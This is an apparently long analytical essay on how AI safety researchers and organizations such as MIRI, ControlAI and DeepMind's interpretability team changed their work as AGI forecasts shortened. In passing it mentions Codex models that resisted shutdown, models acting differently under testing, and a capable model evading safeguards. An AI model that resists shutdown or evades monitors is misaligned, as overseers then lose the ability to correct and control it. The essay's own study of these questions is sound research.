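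In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argued that most politicians had never heard the case that AI poses an extinction risk. Other organizations had told him that the subject was outside the Overton window, and some advised him to talk about current problems instead. He thought they had mistaken politicians' ignorance of the subject for rejection of it. He argued that a campaign has to get politicians' attention, inform them, persuade them and give them something to do. He considered persuasion the easiest part, because people already care about staying alive. ControlAI uses cold emails to get politicians' attention and meetings to inform them, and by February 2026 it was focusing more on getting them to act.

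*Best practices already exist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example of the caution Alfour complains about. About ten civil society groups that privately believed in the risk of extinction signed a joint document that named no risks. Alfour thinks this happens because the field keeps finding respectable alternatives to telling the public the truth, such as safety jobs at AI companies, evaluations, interpretability and think tanks. He thinks the world is not short of this kind of technical research while companies race towards superintelligence. Like MIRI's leaders, he had expected AGI soon for years before he put politics first, so his forecast can't fully explain the change.

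### ControlAI's figures

The group's results are mostly self-reported. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), which Miotti posted in March 2026, the group claimed that its staff of fewer than 15 had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. It also took credit for two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026 and for hearings in the Canadian parliament at which Miotti, Leahy and MIRI's Malo Bourgon testified.

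lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, and a co-author compared its British campaign with eight others. Both belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and they disclosed this and asked for criticism. By 5 May 2026 the group reported 125 supporters after more than 160 meetings. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, almost equally divided between the Commons and the Lords, and the rest sat in the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed its statement after a briefing.

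On these figures, ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, compared with 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign that began in 2020. Counting only MPs, ControlAI grew more slowly than the People's Pledge, which demanded a referendum on membership of the European Union. ControlAI had about 46 MPs after 16 months, while the People's Pledge won 87 in about 12. The People's Pledge had a popular cause and well-connected leaders, whereas ControlAI had no established issue and no contacts in parliament.

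### What the signatures are worth

Signatories to the statement agree that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. The statement attributes the concern about extinction to scientists and company heads. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, but the statement doesn't call for one, so politicians can sign it without supporting a ban.

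In February 2026 a commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* counted only 35 of 650 MPs among the supporters and noted that 33 had just signed a motion about chatbots. The commenter looked up what five of the 35 had said about AI and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. Another reader argued that politicians will sign a vague statement as soon as someone informs them, but won't pass a law that costs companies a lot of money unless they accept the whole argument behind it. Alfour replied that he was trying to build a series of public actions, each harder than the last.

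There is some evidence of that progression. In March 2026 a group of MPs proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which resembles the off switch that MIRI had proposed two years earlier. By early May the House of Commons had not considered it.

The campaign's results support part of Alfour's argument. Half of the politicians he briefed signed a statement, and they would not have signed even a mild one if the subject had been unmentionable. But politicians who accept a meeting are probably more receptive than those who ignore the email. ControlAI also briefed mostly backbenchers. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

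Public pressure may be harder to create than sympathy in a private meeting. *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk were the least effective at moving people to act in every demographic group, and those about risks to jobs and children were the most effective. This suggests that ControlAI will struggle if passing a law requires many voters to demand it because of extinction risk. The finding is consistent with Alfour's experience with lawmakers, who have a professional duty to listen to warnings about national security.

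ControlAI, whose US work Leahy now leads, says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the senator called for a permanent ban that September. He had also met Yudkowsky and Soares, so his proposal doesn't prove that ControlAI's briefings worked. In Canada, ControlAI published a separate statement calling for an international prohibition on superintelligence. Kokotajlo endorsed it, although his own plan would allow superintelligence once researchers had solved alignment.

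ControlAI's plan also has to succeed before AGI arrives. At the rate of its first 16 months, the group would take more than nine years to sign up a majority of the House of Commons. Campaigns can speed up, and governments can act before most MPs have signed anything. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law had more than 100 staff and some 200,000 people writing to their MPs. The government announced a bill after 18 months, and parliament passed it after three and a half years. If Kokotajlo's median is right, ControlAI has less time than that, and it is asking for an international ban rather than a national law.

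## How far the field moved, and how much of it forecasts explain

The forecasts in this table use different definitions of AGI, and some people revised theirs later.

| Who | When | Work before | Work after | Stated timeline | Other reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2023–2024 | Alignment theory | Policy and public communication | Median of nine years in a staff poll | Little hope for technical research; officials and the public had begun to listen |
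| Abram Demski | June 2024 | Agent foundations at MIRI | The same, independently | None | Tiling could become a general theory of trust |
| John Wentworth and David Lorell | No change | Natural abstraction | The same | Two to three years, or about ten | People must understand alignment to judge research done by AI |
| Beth Barnes | 2022 | Ways of supervising AI | Evaluations | None | Nobody could predict the pace of AI, so someone should keep checking |
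| Lawrence Chan | 2023, and again in 2024 | Value learning, interpretability | Evaluations | Human-level AI probably by 2035 | Theory had a poor record; experiments had taught more |
| Buck Shlegeris and Redwood Research | 2023–2025 | Open-ended research | Simple safeguards and advice for AI companies | Planned on four years before the "endgame" | Companies would need experts on narrow problems |
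| Center on Long-Term Risk | 2025 | Broader research on AI conflict | Personas and safe Pareto improvements | None | Malicious AI might cause suffering deliberately |
| Google DeepMind's interpretability team | 2025 | Full reverse-engineering | Narrower problems on current models | Two to five years plausible | Autoencoders lost to simple methods; better models to study |
| Andrew Critch | 2022, and about 2024 | Game theory and alignment | A games company, then healthcare | 80 percent by the end of 2029 | Obedient AI would not stop an economy from abandoning people |
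| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2024 | Research at OpenAI | Public scenarios | Four years, given in 2023 | Lost confidence in OpenAI |
| Gabriel Alfour and Connor Leahy | From 2024 | An alignment company | Political campaigning | "Short" since April 2022 | Most politicians had never heard the case |

Researchers with similar forecasts made opposite choices. Critch and Kokotajlo both expected AGI before 2030 but chose quite different work. Wentworth kept working on theory when MIRI did not, even though his shorter forecast was well below the median there. Benson-Tilsen doubted short forecasts but still left alignment theory.

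A forecast gives researchers a deadline, but to choose a project they also have to judge how long the work will take and whether AI could finish it for them. MIRI's leaders, Chan and the DeepMind team had all lost confidence in the research they gave up, while Wentworth and Demski had not lost confidence in theirs.

How much a shorter forecast matters depends on how short it gets. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, is constant. With a median of 18 years, roughly the Metaculus forecast for general AI in October 2022, a ten-year programme has a 68 percent chance of finishing before AGI arrives, and a two-year project has a 93 percent chance. With a median of ten years, the forecast in March 2023, the chances are 50 and 87 percent. That change cuts the programme's expected value by about a quarter, while a theorist who lowers their estimate of its chance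 of working from 20 percent to 5 cuts it by three quarters. But with a median of three years, the programme has only a 10 percent chance of finishing in time and the two-year project still has a 63 percent chance, so the forecast alone could be enough reason to choose the project over the programme.

### Counts of researchers by area

Arb Research publishes a yearly list of active research agendas in technical AI safety, with a rough estimate of how many full-time-equivalent researchers work on each. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the compilers used only public information and spent about an hour on each entry. They spent about two hours on each entry for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).

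| Area | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of capabilities | 13 at ARC, about 50 elsewhere | over 100 | over 100 |
| Reverse-engineering of networks | about 80 | over 100, in a broader category | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | no separate entry | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | no entry | no entry | 30–60 |
| Agent foundations | no single entry | 2, for one small group | no estimate |
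| Natural abstraction | about 2 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The learning-theoretic agenda is Vanessa Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory of agents that would cover both humans and AI. The 2024 figure of 2 for agent foundations is unusually well sourced, because the researcher who led the group supplied it in a comment.

Changes from one edition to the next are poor evidence of how the field moved. According to the 2025 edition's *Methodology*, the compilers reorganized the categories, allowed people to appear under several agendas, and included about 800 links, compared with 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. They attributed the increase to both a more thorough search and growth in the field, which they put at around 20 percent a year. The 2023 edition estimated that about 1,000 people adjusted the behaviour of companies' models through further training. The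 2024 edition put the number at over 1,000, and the 2025 edition at "over 500 in some sense". It is very unlikely that half of these people left within a year, so much of the drop probably came from a change in method.

The estimate of 30 to 60 people for pragmatic interpretability, the approach that the DeepMind team announced, is especially unreliable. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers among the people involved. The entry for miscellaneous interpretability has the same estimate and begins with the same names, so the compilers may have copied one from the other. The edition covers work up to 30 November 2025, the day before the DeepMind team's announcement, so the people counted can't be researchers who followed the team's example.

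The counts of papers and posts are a little more reliable. The LessWrong version of *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) lists 3 outputs under pragmatic interpretability, 33 under reverse-engineering and 44 under sparse autoencoders and similar methods. A reader from one of the listed organizations found that the links to its three outputs worked but the titles were invented, probably by a language model. But the gap between 3 outputs and the 77 in the other two categories suggests that most interpretability researchers were still doing the kind of work that Nanda's team had given up.

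### Growth and newcomers

The yearly lists leave out policy and campaigning, so a theorist who moves to policy disappears from them. The 2024 edition lists MIRI's Agent Foundations team in its "graveyard" of inactive projects and describes MIRI as a policy organization.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people did technical AI safety research in 2025 and about 500 did non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in its author's 2022 estimates. The author found organizations with web searches and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many staff worked on safety. Readers pointed out that this misses academics and others who work on safety outside safety organizations. The list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

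The estimate of fivefold growth in non-technical work is probably too high. Of the 489 non-technical staff on the list, 294 work at organizations founded before 2023. Unless those organizations roughly tripled in size, the 2022 estimate missed many of their employees. Another 50 people work at the European AI Office, a regulator set up in 2024, and few of them are likely to be former alignment researchers.

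If the totals are roughly right, at most 400 of the 1,100 people working in the field in 2025 were there in 2022, so newcomers could have changed its composition without anyone changing their mind. For example, if 60 of 300 technical researchers work on theory and 300 newcomers all choose experiments, the share working on theory falls from 20 percent to 10 percent even if every theorist keeps working on theory.

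Newcomers also received different career advice and had different ways into the field. The 2024 edition of the yearly list noted that 80,000 Hours had made governance research its top recommended career, a place technical safety had held for four years. The 2023 edition noted that interpretability was easy to enter because it offered so many ready-made projects. Separating the effect of newcomers from that of researchers who changed topics would require tracking only people who were already working in the field in 2022. If forecasts had changed minds across the field, those people should have changed topics too.

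In agent foundations, the growth analysis counts ten people at MIRI until 2024 and eight at three other groups in 2025. It lists MIRI again as an advocacy organization founded in 2024. It omits Demski, Garrabrant, Wentworth and Lorell, who kept working on theory outside any listed organization, so it overstates the decline in theory.

### Other causes

Better models gave researchers more to experiment on. The 2023 edition introduced its section on theory with the remark that "this used to be all we could do". The 2025 edition listed emergent misalignment, which the Center on Long-Term Risk helped discover, as a new agenda with 17 outputs and an estimated 10 to 50 researchers. If better models were the main cause, people with long forecasts should have moved to experiments as readily as people with short ones. Better models can't explain MIRI's move to policy, though.

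The reasoning models that shortened many forecasts also gave some theorists a reason to continue their work. Older safety theory assumed that AI would be trained mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, so the theory had seemed less relevant to early language models. The 2024 edition pointed out that o1's training relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, which made some of the old concerns relevant again.

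Disappointing results should lead people to stop a line of work soon after the results appear, whether or not forecasts have changed. That fits the DeepMind team, which lowered the priority of autoencoders after its probe experiments. It fits the rest of the field less well, since the estimated number of people working on autoencoders and similar methods rose between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Most of these researchers could read the same negative results and forecasts as Nanda's team, so neither was enough to make everyone change their work.

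Funders favoured experiments and evaluations over theory. For 2023 and 2024, the compilers of the yearly list found $60,000 in announced grants for the two-person agent foundations group and $123,000 for Kosoy's agenda. They found $4.9 million for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and guessed that evaluations as a whole had received tens of millions. Funders also read forecasts, so their grants are partly a response to them. If money were the main reason researchers changed course, those with secure funding should have done so less often than the rest. MIRI had ample reserves when it turned to policy, which counts against money as the cause in its case.

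Companies have their own reasons to hire safety staff. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed the research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and the incentives behind it. The review included work to prevent large-scale misuse as well as accidents, so a safety job at a company is not necessarily an alignment job. According to the 2024 edition of the yearly list, one of OpenAI's safety groups had 80 staff, many of whom worked on offensive language and copyright. Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up less than 5 percent of staff at each of five large AI companies.

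Public attention is a good explanation for moves into politics but not for moves into experiments. In the growth analysis, non-technical work began to grow faster around 2023, when campaigners founded ControlAI and PauseAI. Some people also had a reason that had little to do with timing. Michael Dickens, reviewing what could make advanced AI go well, chose to focus on policy advocacy over technical research mainly because far fewer people were doing it. The growth analysis supports his claim, with about 79 staff at its advocacy organizations compared with about 620 in technical research.

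### What the dates rule out

Three of the decisions came before ChatGPT: MIRI's first cuts to alignment research, Critch's choice to build a business, and Barnes's turn to evaluations. MIRI and Critch also made theirs before the Metaculus dates started moving sharply earlier around the start of 2022, so of the three, only Barnes could have been responding to that shift.

Researchers also changed topics often before ChatGPT. An editor of the 2023 edition wrote that the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field. A list of changes made after 2022 therefore can't show that shorter forecasts caused unusual movement unless researchers changed direction more often than before.

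Forecasts later lengthened, with the Metaculus date for "weakly general AI" slipping by about 16 months between August 2025 and July 2026. If researchers were following forecasts closely, a few might have returned to longer projects. None of the people in the table did, and the DeepMind team announced its preference for quick results during those months. This is only weak evidence that researchers weren't following forecasts closely, because 16 months is small compared with a ten-year programme, and an organization that has let a team go can't easily bring it back.

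On this evidence, forecasts better explain why people preferred work that would produce results soon than which work they chose. Forecasts had their clearest effect on MIRI's Agent Foundations team, and little visible effect on Barnes or the Center on Long-Term Risk. For Chan, Redwood and the DeepMind team, they were one cause among several.

### People who don't announce their choices

Almost everyone in the table wrote publicly about their decision. Suppose 30 of 300 researchers change direction and 15 of them explain why, while only 10 of the other 270 write about their reasons for staying. Readers then find 25 accounts, and 60 percent of them describe a change that only a tenth of the field made. Readers also miss the other 15 people who changed direction, whose reasons may have been different. Someone who moved for a higher salary has less reason to write about it than someone who moved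 because of a forecast.

The yearly lists have a similar bias. The 2024 edition left out exploratory research that had no published manifesto, and *Methodology* acknowledges that the 2025 edition mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". The lists can therefore easily miss a theorist who spends three years on an unpublished idea.

A researcher could get a better sample by starting with a list of alignment researchers made before ChatGPT and asking each of them what they work on now and, if their work changed, what they forecast at the time. Following the names that recur in the yearly lists is a crude version of this, though it leaves out the forecasts. The compilers listed Thomas Kwa in 2023 among the people trying to define optimization mathematically, and in 2025 under METR's tests of autonomy. Sid Black, the Conjecture founder who did not go to ControlAI, appears in 2025 under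 tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves. Shard theory, which models an agent's values as a collection of competing influences, was in the theory section in 2023, but a year later the compilers described it as mostly experimental. Kosoy appears in all three editions with the same agenda.

The 2024 edition's graveyard also names 14 people under the heading "Old-school OpenAI". They include company founders and researchers who never specialized in safety. Kokotajlo is the only one of them in the table.

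## What the shifts cost

### Paid posts in agent foundations

The clearest loss was MIRI's Agent Foundations team. MIRI announced the team's departure in June 2024 but named only Scott Garrabrant and did not say how many people were leaving with him. The team's ten positions were more than half of the agent foundations positions listed in the growth analysis, assuming the other groups were about the same size in 2024 as in 2025. The real share was smaller, because the analysis omits independent theorists.

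In a comment under the announcement, one reader said they had spent a few weeks advising the departing theorists on forming an organization and looking for a fiscal sponsor. At first the reader thought the decision was very bad and drafted an open letter against it, because they wanted the theory to be ready if AI systems became able to speed up the research. After talking to the team, the reader didn't publish the letter, having concluded that the theorists would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than working for an organization that had lost hope in them. The new arrangement looked likely to work for most of the theorists individually, but the group had not agreed on a leader or a programme. Another reader thought the group shouldn't try to agree on a programme yet.

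The new jobs that have since become public are less secure than the old ones. Demski depends on grants and donations, and his employer, AFFINE, has had to ask donors for its organizers' wages. The team's two best-known theorists stayed in the field, so it lost less research than one might expect from the number of jobs lost, but young mathematicians now have fewer places to apply.

### Who would do the research during a pause

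A reader of the newsletter objected that a pause is useful only if someone uses the extra time. The reader understood why an organization campaigning for a pause would restructure its research, but not why it would refuse even to sponsor work on problems it thinks humanity must solve. The reader argued that even if the plan was to leave alignment to genetically enhanced people, those people would benefit from as much earlier work as possible.

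Another participant said the aim should be to maximize the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of alignment insights. Suppose AGI is nine years away, the median in MIRI's 2023 poll, and a campaign delays it by ten years. At the normal rate, researchers would do 19 years' worth of work before AGI. If the campaign permanently halved the rate, they would do 9.5 years' worth, hardly more than the nine they would have done with no campaign. If the rate was halved for the first nine years and recovered when the pause began, they would do 14.5. Losing ten of several hundred technical researchers would not halve the overall rate, but it could come close to halving the rate in agent foundations, the field that particularly worried MIRI's critics.

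Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and that he expected it to sponsor more. MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it, though he thought the world was better for having it. He said MIRI was open to alignment projects whether or not their value depended on a pause. Someone asked for examples, and nobody in the discussion gave one.

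This matters less if a pause lasts indefinitely, because there is time to build a field from nothing. If the pause is short or fragile, people need to have trained before it starts. A reader of MIRI's strategy post from that January made this point about mind uploading, which MIRI's leaders hoped would produce smarter alignment researchers.

### Months of transition

Changing direction also takes time away from the work itself. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that he lost months of research in 2024. A member of MIRI's communications staff said that MIRI looked quieter in 2024 than in 2023 in large part because of the work of changing strategy.

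Two outsiders who argued at length under the June newsletter agreed that MIRI was producing little for its size and budget. One complained that Nate Soares had written nothing about alignment on LessWrong for about six months, and wanted MIRI to use its technical knowledge to persuade other researchers, because officials would hear from those researchers too. The other thought MIRI should first talk to officials who were still undecided. Both were writing early in the transition. MIRI published its book 20 months after the strategy post, almost a fifth of the nine years in its median forecast, though it had also been answering consultations and writing papers.

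MIRI hired new people for policy and publicity instead of redirecting its theorists, whose experience with proofs about self-modifying agents was of little use in briefing senators. It therefore avoided most of the burden of retraining, but also gave up the use of skills that had taken the theorists years to acquire.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had a much easier change to make. Its members had learned to form competing explanations of a model's behaviour and design experiments to distinguish between them. They found this skill almost as useful for choosing a small edit to a prompt as for changing a network's internal activity.

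### Ngo's criticism of the field

Richard Ngo's complaint about the DeepMind team in December 2025 extended beyond interpretability to several kinds of work that, in his view, did not even aim to solve alignment. These included Barnes's evaluations, Kokotajlo's scenarios, forecasting at Open Philanthropy, frightening demonstrations of AI behaviour, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to use) and bills such as California's SB 1047. He thought most of the field had come to act as if its goal were to write a persuasive memo to politicians. He had first written "almost the entire field", but toned it down after another researcher objected.

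Ngo felt that everyone, including MIRI's leaders, had given up on reaching a fundamental understanding of intelligence. MIRI's leaders had once tried to reach it and knew what they were abandoning. He feared that the next generation would give up on this aim without ever having known about it.

In the discussion that followed, Ngo withdrew the term "marginalist" for the people he was criticizing, because it grouped those who work mainly for political results with those who use engineering to make models better aligned. He wanted more people to do science, meaning work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let researchers know in advance whether an alignment method will succeed. He thought the DeepMind team was moving from science to engineering and might drift into politics. For example, a way to stop models from behaving differently when tested could help engineers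 repair a model, but it could also end up as better evidence to show politicians and company heads.

Ngo suspected that this came from the growing influence of effective altruism, whose followers tend to choose work by its expected effect on the world, though he thought the full explanation was probably more complicated. He did not blame short forecasts for any of it. His objection to planning for results within ten years is about time, but the DeepMind team wanted such results even if AGI was 20 years away. So if the field has lost some of its ambition, forecasts explain only part of that.

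He also relied on his impression of the field and gave no figures. Many interpretability researchers were still pursuing the older aims. The post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared on the same forum four days after the DeepMind team's announcement.

### The replies to Ngo

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from the kind of work Ngo was dismissing. He named several projects that could prevent a catastrophe, such as AI control, which aims to keep people safe even from a misaligned model, and monitoring a model's written reasoning. He accepted that researchers might not know in advance that these would be enough.

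Shah also argued that the chance of success in a complicated situation usually follows a logistic curve, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* stands for how favourable the situation is. A small improvement in *x* raises *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that improvement. The multiplier is 0.25 at a 50 percent chance of success and about 0.02 at 2 percent, so the same modest safeguard raises the chance of success roughly 13 times as much at 50 percent as at 2 percent. This helps explain why MIRI's leaders, who think success very unlikely, see little value in small steps. But Ngo puts the chance of doom below 50 percent, and Shah found it odd that someone with that estimate would dismiss engineering.

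Shah said a person could hold both views if, for example, they thought that the world was either almost certainly safe or almost certainly doomed, or that people couldn't tell which changes were improvements. Ngo's position is close to the second. He said that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were roughly the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him, and that he couldn't tell whether evaluations and almost all governance work helped or harmed. Shah answered that any group in the field, including the scientists, has at least a 10 percent chance of making things worse, and that this doesn't make its expected benefit zero.

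Another participant did not expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought work like this could still reduce the risk a great deal. If five independent safeguards each removed 15 percent of the remaining risk, together they would remove about 56 percent. They would remove much less if they all failed for the same reason, such as a capable model recognizing and evading them all. Ngo's case for deeper understanding is strongest when safeguards could fail together in this way.

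Kokotajlo was surprised to be on Ngo's list, since his group writes plans meant to solve nearly all the problems at once. Ngo replied that he counts political work as ambitious only if it tries to change the political system itself, not just to get something from it. That is a very high bar, and it would also exclude the treaty MIRI wants.

Someone else questioned whether curiosity was a good guide. They said it had motivated most of their own work, but also much of the AI progress that now worried everyone. They thought that even a safety researcher could do harm by following an interest without thinking about strategy, for instance by solving the visible problems and leaving the hidden ones. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that the field set this goal aside when it began to build ever larger networks and chase measurable scores. He admitted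 that it is easy to fit history to such a theory in hindsight.

One participant thought the safety community used to care too much about principled approaches and that the current generation might be making the opposite mistake. If so, some of what Ngo counts as a loss corrected the earlier mistake.

### Newcomers who might have stayed away

When MIRI announced its new strategy, one reader predicted that the strategy would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. Many commenters agreed with MIRI, and the reader thought some of them could have helped solve the alignment problem.

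MIRI's reputation gives its pessimism extra weight. In one forum discussion, a participant wrote that MIRI had stopped funding safety research altogether, and that its leaders' judgement should count in any debate about less popular approaches. MIRI was still funding a little research. Another participant shared MIRI's pessimism about its former programme but not about every kind of agent foundations, and mentioned natural abstraction and several theories that MIRI had hardly considered. The second participant told the first to argue for the position directly instead of citing an organization.

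In an earlier short post about whether to pause AI, written while he worked at OpenAI, Richard Ngo imagined the safety community as the people who knew most about the newest models. The best young machine learning researchers would keep joining them for the interesting conversations. A movement known mainly for despair and campaigning would presumably attract fewer of these researchers.

The available figures don't show an exodus. The growth analysis estimates that the number of people in technical AI safety doubled between 2022 and 2025, when MIRI was most publicly pessimistic. The field might have grown faster without that pessimism, or the publicity might have brought in more people than it drove away. The yearly lists show less growth in theoretical work, but few funders were paying for it anyway. To test whether the pessimism drove people away, someone would have to find people who considered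 alignment research but chose something else, and ask them why.

### Dependence on AI companies

Many of the methods that researchers moved to need an AI company's cooperation, whereas theoretical work needs no one's permission. The DeepMind team told outside researchers that its approach would suit them too, but acknowledged that its advice mostly left out its own significant advantages, such as access to Google's best models, their training data and plenty of computing power. Even this team could not find out why some of OpenAI's Codex models resisted shutdown, because OpenAI had not released them for others to examine.

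Research on safeguards also loses most of its value if companies don't adopt them. Shlegeris has written that he spends most of his time on measures that AI companies could take on a low safety budget, and on how to get them to raise that budget a little. His research can be used in a real system much sooner than a theory of trust can, but only if the companies stay interested.

OpenAI started its Superalignment team in 2023 with a four-year deadline to solve alignment, and disbanded it the following year after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and named eight more researchers who had left by late August, including John Schulman, a co-founder of the company. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission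 alignment team*, OpenAI later broke up another group and moved its seven members elsewhere. This is weaker evidence of a change in research, because that group had promoted the company's stated mission.

A nonprofit can close a team too, as MIRI did a month after Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI. But Demski could keep working on the same problems at home, whereas someone who leaves OpenAI loses access to its unreleased models.

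Closeness to a company can also discourage criticism. In the same newsletter, MIRI relayed a report by Kelsey Piper of Vox that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticize it or lose their vested shares. OpenAI later told former employees that it would not enforce this. Some people held back criticism without any such agreement. The essay *What just happened?*, whose author joined OpenAI in 2021, criticizes alignment researchers at length for their reluctance to challenge AI companies. The author admits downvoting a post on the subject by Adam Shimi, apparently out of fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI.

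The essay's main charge is that alignment researchers at AI companies helped speed up AI development. Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Schulman's team at OpenAI built WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. Some members joined the team partly because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. According to the essay, much of ChatGPT's code came from WebGPT.

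Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. The essay's author responds by citing an OpenAI experiment in which people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. The experiment shows that feedback made answers much more pleasing, but it doesn't show how many fewer people would have used ChatGPT without it.

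All this is a warning about what can happen when more alignment researchers work closely with companies, but it isn't a cost of the shifts that followed ChatGPT, because it happened before them. If the author is right, alignment researchers helped cause the short forecasts that their colleagues later had to respond to.

### Which costs can be undone

If AGI comes later than expected, the DeepMind team could return to reverse-engineering fairly easily. It still has its papers, tools and staff, and Google DeepMind continues to release autoencoders. An evaluator who has spent three years testing models can also go back to experiments on the same models.

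Rebuilding a group of theorists is harder. If Demski had also given up tiling, for example, a later team would have had to rediscover many unpublished results. MIRI would also find it awkward to return to its former role, since it has said publicly that today's researchers should not attempt alignment. One reader of the June 2024 newsletter asked whether an institute that wanted to ban research on machine intelligence should still be called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

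A temporary absence reduces a research programme's chance of finishing before AGI much less than a permanent one does. Someone who leaves a ten-year programme for three years and then returns will finish after 13. The absence makes the work too late only if AGI arrives between the tenth year and the thirteenth. With a median forecast of ten years and a constant yearly chance, the probability of that is 2^(−1) − 2^(−1.3), or about 9 percent. A researcher who never returns loses the whole 50 percent chance of finishing in time. Most of the loss therefore comes from shifts that become permanent because a team has scattered or its members have lost touch with the subject.

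Researchers can't take back the help they gave AI companies if it speeds up AI. Lost ambition may also be hard to restore if Ngo is right that newcomers no longer learn what the field once hoped to achieve.

### The cost of not moving

Researchers who stay with a failing programme also lose time. MIRI spent more than three years on the engineering-heavy projects that Soares said had largely failed. The DeepMind team thinks it made "significant tactical errors" with autoencoders in 2024 and would have learned much faster if it had tested them on real tasks from the start. Some of the later work on autoencoders may prove valuable. But according to the yearly list, 50 to 100 people were still working on such methods in 2025. If only a quarter of them could have been doing something more useful, the field was losing the work of 12 to 25 researchers a year, more than it lost when MIRI's theorists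 gave up their posts.

For agent foundations, the danger is finishing too late. If the theory needs 20 years and the median forecast is nine years, then under the same simple model it has a 21 percent chance of being ready in time. Even if the theory was sound, MIRI would have been paying about ten people for work that would probably miss the deadline.

An unfinished theory might still be useful. The reader who drafted the open letter hoped that AI systems could one day continue it, and the reader who asked about enhanced humans hoped that those humans would. But neither reader could say how much of the theory the AI systems or enhanced humans could use, and a half-finished definition of a trustworthy successor may not help an engineer at all.

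Waiting can also mean missing an opportunity. When Bourgon spoke at the Senate forum in December 2023, politicians had just begun to ask about extinction, and MIRI could not know how long their interest would last.

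## Whether the shifts were justified

Whether a researcher's decision to change their work was sound depends on what they could have known at the time. Someone who gave up a theory in 2024 because it needed fifteen more years of work and they expected AGI within ten may have decided correctly, even if AGI turns out to be thirty years away. By December 2026, the results of such decisions were only partly known.

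### The case for moving

The simplest argument for leaving theory is that research finished after AGI arrives comes too late to affect how people build it. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year and the median forecast is ten years. A theory that takes fifteen years then has about a 0.35 chance of being finished in time, while an applied project that takes a little over two years has about a 0.85 chance. If unfinished work is worth nothing, theory is the better choice only if a finished theory is worth more than 0.85 / 0.35, or about 2.4, times as much as a finished applied project.

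Many theorists would accept that condition. A theory that let engineers design a safe system on purpose could be worth far more than 2.4 times as much as a better test for dishonesty in current models. But the researcher must also consider whether the theory will work at all.

### Handing unfinished work to AI

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, published in April 2025, the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov disputed the assumption that unfinished work is worth nothing. He argued that once AI systems can do research, people will have to tell them what to work on, and can only point them towards ideas that someone has already developed far enough to describe. Without even a half-finished theory, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov therefore thought it worth advancing a theory as far as possible in the years or months that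 remained, even if humans alone would need decades to finish it. He thought this applied especially to agent foundations, which is less likely than interpretability to have uses soon.

Suppose such a hand-off would save 40 percent of the value of any unfinished project. In the invented example, theory would then keep 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.61 of its full value, and applied work would keep 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.91. A finished theory would now have to be worth only about 1.5 times as much as a finished applied project.

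The hand-off matters even more when time is short. With a median forecast of three years, the theory project's chance is about 0.03 and the applied project's is about 0.58. The theory would have to be worth about 19 times as much as the applied project without a hand-off, but only 1.8 times as much with one. However, 40 percent is generous for someone with three years to work on a fifteen-year problem, because they would have much less to hand over.

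One reader of Nesov's post objected that AI systems will continue a theory only if whoever controls them wants it continued. Theorists should therefore, in this reader's view, spend more effort on convincing the leaders of AI companies and on becoming people those companies would hire to supervise AI researchers. Another reader answered that several companies compete closely and sell nearly their best models to the public, so outsiders can use the models to work on their own ideas. Others doubted that this would last, because a company whose AI could automate research might keep most of its computing power for itself or withhold its best models for security reasons. A year later, Chan mentions in *Have we already lost?* (2026), Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public because people could use it to exploit weaknesses in software.

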